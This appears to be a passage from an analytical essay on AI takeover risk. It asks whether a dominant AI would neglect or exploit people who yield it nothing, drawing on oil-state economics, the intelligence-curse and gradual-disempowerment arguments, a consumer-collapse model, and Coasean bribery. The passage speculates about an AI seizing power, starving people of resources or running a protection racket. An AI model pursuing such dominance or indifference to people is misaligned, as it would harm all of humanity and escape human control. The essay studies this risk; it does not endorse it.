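Rentier states that live on oil usually have less reason to clear people away, because most of their citizens don't live on top of an oil field. The danger for those citizens is neglect. According to *The Intelligence Curse*, by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, such a state invests just enough to get the oil out of the ground and to the ports. It has little reason to develop its people into taxpayers, because it doesn't need their money.

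Drago and Laine's first example is the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has minerals worth more than $24 trillion and where almost three quarters of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. This isn't a clean test, because most of those minerals are still underground and bring in no revenue, and the country has been through decades of conflict.

A more useful comparison, which Drago and Laine take from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, is between Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, when autocrats who would rule for decades came to power. Both later received slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, far below the Middle Eastern average. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109 over the same period, and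 most people remained in abject poverty. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, list Oman among the oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty, but Oman's mortality figures make that hard to believe.

Neither ruler needed his people's taxes, so something else must explain the difference. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers in oil states want above all to stay in power, and that they build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Otherwise they tend to share the money among a small circle. A comparison of two countries can't prove this, and Sultan Qaboos of Oman may have cared more about his subjects than President Obiang of Equatorial Guinea did.

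Norway, whose oil fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen, is generous for a different reason. It was a stable democracy with an honest civil service long before it found oil, so politicians who kept the money for themselves would have had to face voters. Drago and Laine cite research showing that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but states that were already fairly democratic did not.

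Voters in Norway and potential rebels in Oman could both threaten the people in charge. A dominant AI would face neither threat, so only one of these explanations, the ruler's concern for his subjects, could apply to it. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people for long even under human autocrats. A ruler can go back to repression once the danger has passed, and AI surveillance and armed drones could make an uprising hopeless.

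### States and firms that stop needing people

Drago and Laine argue that a powerful organisation looks after ordinary people for two reasons. People bring it money, as taxes or profits, and they can affect its hold on power. The "intelligence curse" begins when AI removes the first reason. A state would then rely on taxes from AI companies, much as Saudi Arabia gets about 75 per cent of its revenue from oil. Taxes on companies made up only 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, and Drago and Laine would take a large rise in that share as a sign that the curse was beginning.

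Drago and Laine expect this curse to be stronger than the oil curse. Oil runs out, so a sensible oil state has some reason to develop other industries. An oil state also still needs people as soldiers and officials, and AI could replace them too. One common reply is that parents will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine answer that this won't matter much if nobody with money has a reason to fund the school.

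They also give an older example of a technology changing how many people a ruler needed. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron made it possible to arm a large part of the population, and power and wealth became more evenly spread. An army of machines would reverse this because it would need hardly any soldiers.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI ever tried to seize power. Economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because neither can function without human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. A firm that replaces its staff with AI can outcompete one that doesn't, and a state that does the same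 can outcompete its neighbours. People as a whole may become unnecessary even if each firm and state acts reasonably and every AI does what its owner asks.

Attempts to help can make the problem worse. If a government taxes AI companies and gives everyone an income, people can pay their bills, but they now rely on payments from a government that no longer needs their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild and a severe outcome. In the mild one, people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the severe one, the economy booms, but AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities. The sheep farmers displaced the Highland tenants in the same way. They could pay more for the land, so the tenants were ruined without anyone having to hate them or plan it. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in such an economy to cattle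 on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. The comparison may be too optimistic, because farmers feed cattle in order to sell them, and an AI would have no such reason to feed people who yield nothing.

Some people doubt that political power depends so heavily on work. The forum essay *The benevolence of the butcher* imagines 10,000 people who own all the AI and robots, trade among themselves and leave everyone else to fend for themselves. A commenter replies that citizens would still have the vote, and that a state could tax these owners or own the machines itself. The owners would also depend on the state to enforce the legal titles that make up most of their wealth. The commenter doubts that workers' 60 per cent share of national income is what keeps American democracy alive. The essay's author answers that institutions might last for a while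 out of habit, but that people in power would gradually discover what they could now get away with.

This is an argument about human societies, and both sides make reasonable points. If the ruler is itself an AI, most of the commenter's reassurance disappears. A dominant AI doesn't need anyone to enforce its title to a factory, and nobody can vote it out. The remedies that Drago and Laine propose, such as stronger democratic institutions and wider access to AI, could help prevent an AI from becoming dominant, but they would come too late afterwards. (Drago and Laine themselves expect several competing powers, with no single one in charge of everything.)

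Human owners also need many of the things other people need. The 10,000 in the essay might neglect everyone else, but they would still want breathable air and farmland, and would probably have relatives outside the group. An AI ruler would not need to keep any part of the Earth fit for humans.

The Indonesian checkpoints suggested that people might fare better under one dominant AI than under several. The competition described in *Gradual Disempowerment* is another reason to think so, because anyone who spends resources on people, including a state, falls behind rivals who don't. An AI without rivals could be generous at no risk to itself, though it would still need a motive.

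### Would an AI still need customers?

Many people doubt that an economy could abandon its consumers, because somebody has to buy what the factories make. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) models this idea. In the model, AI replaces all skilled workers, and human "oligarchs" each own the best technology for making one product. People buy one unit of each product, from most to least needed, until their money runs out.

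Suppose each worker earns 10 units, and every product sells for 1 unit but takes only 0.5 to make. Workers can afford the first ten products. The oligarch who makes the fifth product earns 0.5 on each customer, while the one who makes the twelfth sells nothing. If the government takes a third of all profits and shares the money equally among workers, each of them can buy 12 products. The results per worker are:

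| | No tax | One-third tax on profits |
|---|---|---|
| Products each worker buys | 10 | 12 |
| Profit on the fifth product | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Profit on the twelfth product | 0 | 0.33 |
| All oligarchs' profits together | 5 | 4 |

The maker of the twelfth product therefore wants a basic income for everyone, and the maker of the fifth opposes it. Saint-Paul also considers a ban on AI, which would preserve skilled jobs and keep the workers who hold them as customers. If a single maker of luxuries controls policy, people receive the basic income. If all the oligarchs lobby over the tax rate, those who sell necessities prevent any redistribution, since people can already afford their products.

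Owners as a group lose when they give people money to buy their products. Each unit they give comes back as sales, but making the goods uses up 0.5 units. The luxury maker gains only because other owners bear most of the cost. A dominant AI would own everything, so it would bear the whole cost and would be giving its products away.

The model also assumes that workers still earn 10 units from simple labour. In general, the number of products they can buy is:

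Products = wage/[price − tax rate × (price − production cost)]

If the wage is zero, people buy nothing at any tax rate, because the only profits that could be shared out come from selling things to them. The argument that owners need customers therefore fails when people yield nothing.

Machines could also be the customers. Irwin and colleagues report that Korinek and Lockwood distinguish a stage in which people are still the main consumers from a later one in which AGI both produces and consumes. Irwin and colleagues think only the most extreme forecasts include the later stage. But an AI that wants space probes already has a use for its steel and can build the probes without selling anything.

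### Could people bribe an AI that doesn't need them?

Thompson's idea that people could bribe such an AI to stop harming them by accident comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who studied how neighbours might bargain over damage one does to the other. Suppose heat from an AI's factories ruins a harvest, and people would give up 100 units to save it. If the AI could prevent the damage for 10 units, people could offer it 20 and both sides would gain. Thompson adds that the greater the harm, the more reason people have to find a way to pay.

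People would struggle to find something to pay the AI with. An AI that needs nothing from them has no use for their grain or money. If the heat threatened their lives, they would offer everything they had, but it would still be worth nothing to the AI. They might own some metal that it wanted, but it could take the metal and go on ruining the harvest.

They could promise future work instead, since nobody can steal work that people haven't done yet. But if the AI valued that work at 20 units, they would no longer be people who yield nothing. The AI would be back in the situation Olson describes and could take the 20 units as tax. It would then protect the harvest only if it would lose more than 10 units by letting the harvest fail.

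Payment could also encourage the AI to do more damage. If it receives 20 units for a repair that takes 10, it has a reason to build another factory that leaks heat. An AI that once harmed people by accident would then be running a protection racket. Thompson says the bribe works only if defining and enforcing its terms doesn't cost too much, but no one can enforce an agreement against a dominant AI.

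People would also have to raise the money, and most would leave others to pay, as in Olson's society of a million. A human government could solve this by taxing everyone, if the AI let one survive.

A successful bribe would therefore have to be something the AI wanted but would spoil by using force. For example, an AI might be curious about how people live when nobody interferes with them, which it could learn only by not interfering. This would give it a reason for restraint, though it might learn everything it wanted from a few thousand people on an island. People could also threaten to destroy something the AI valued with a hidden device, but an AI that people could punish wouldn't be dominant.

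An AI might also spare people for reasons unrelated to what they could yield. Its makers might have partly succeeded in teaching it to care about people, and even slight concern could be enough if sparing them took only a tiny part of its resources. It might also keep a promise, or value living things for their own sake. Human landlords sometimes acted from such motives. During the potato famine, the son of the Countess who had cleared the glens of Sutherland was rich enough to pay for his tenants' relief, while Norman MacLeod, who owned one of the two major estates on Skye, bankrupted himself by helping his. Olson's theory is not evidence for or against an AI behaving like this, because it assumes a ruler who cares only about what he can collect.
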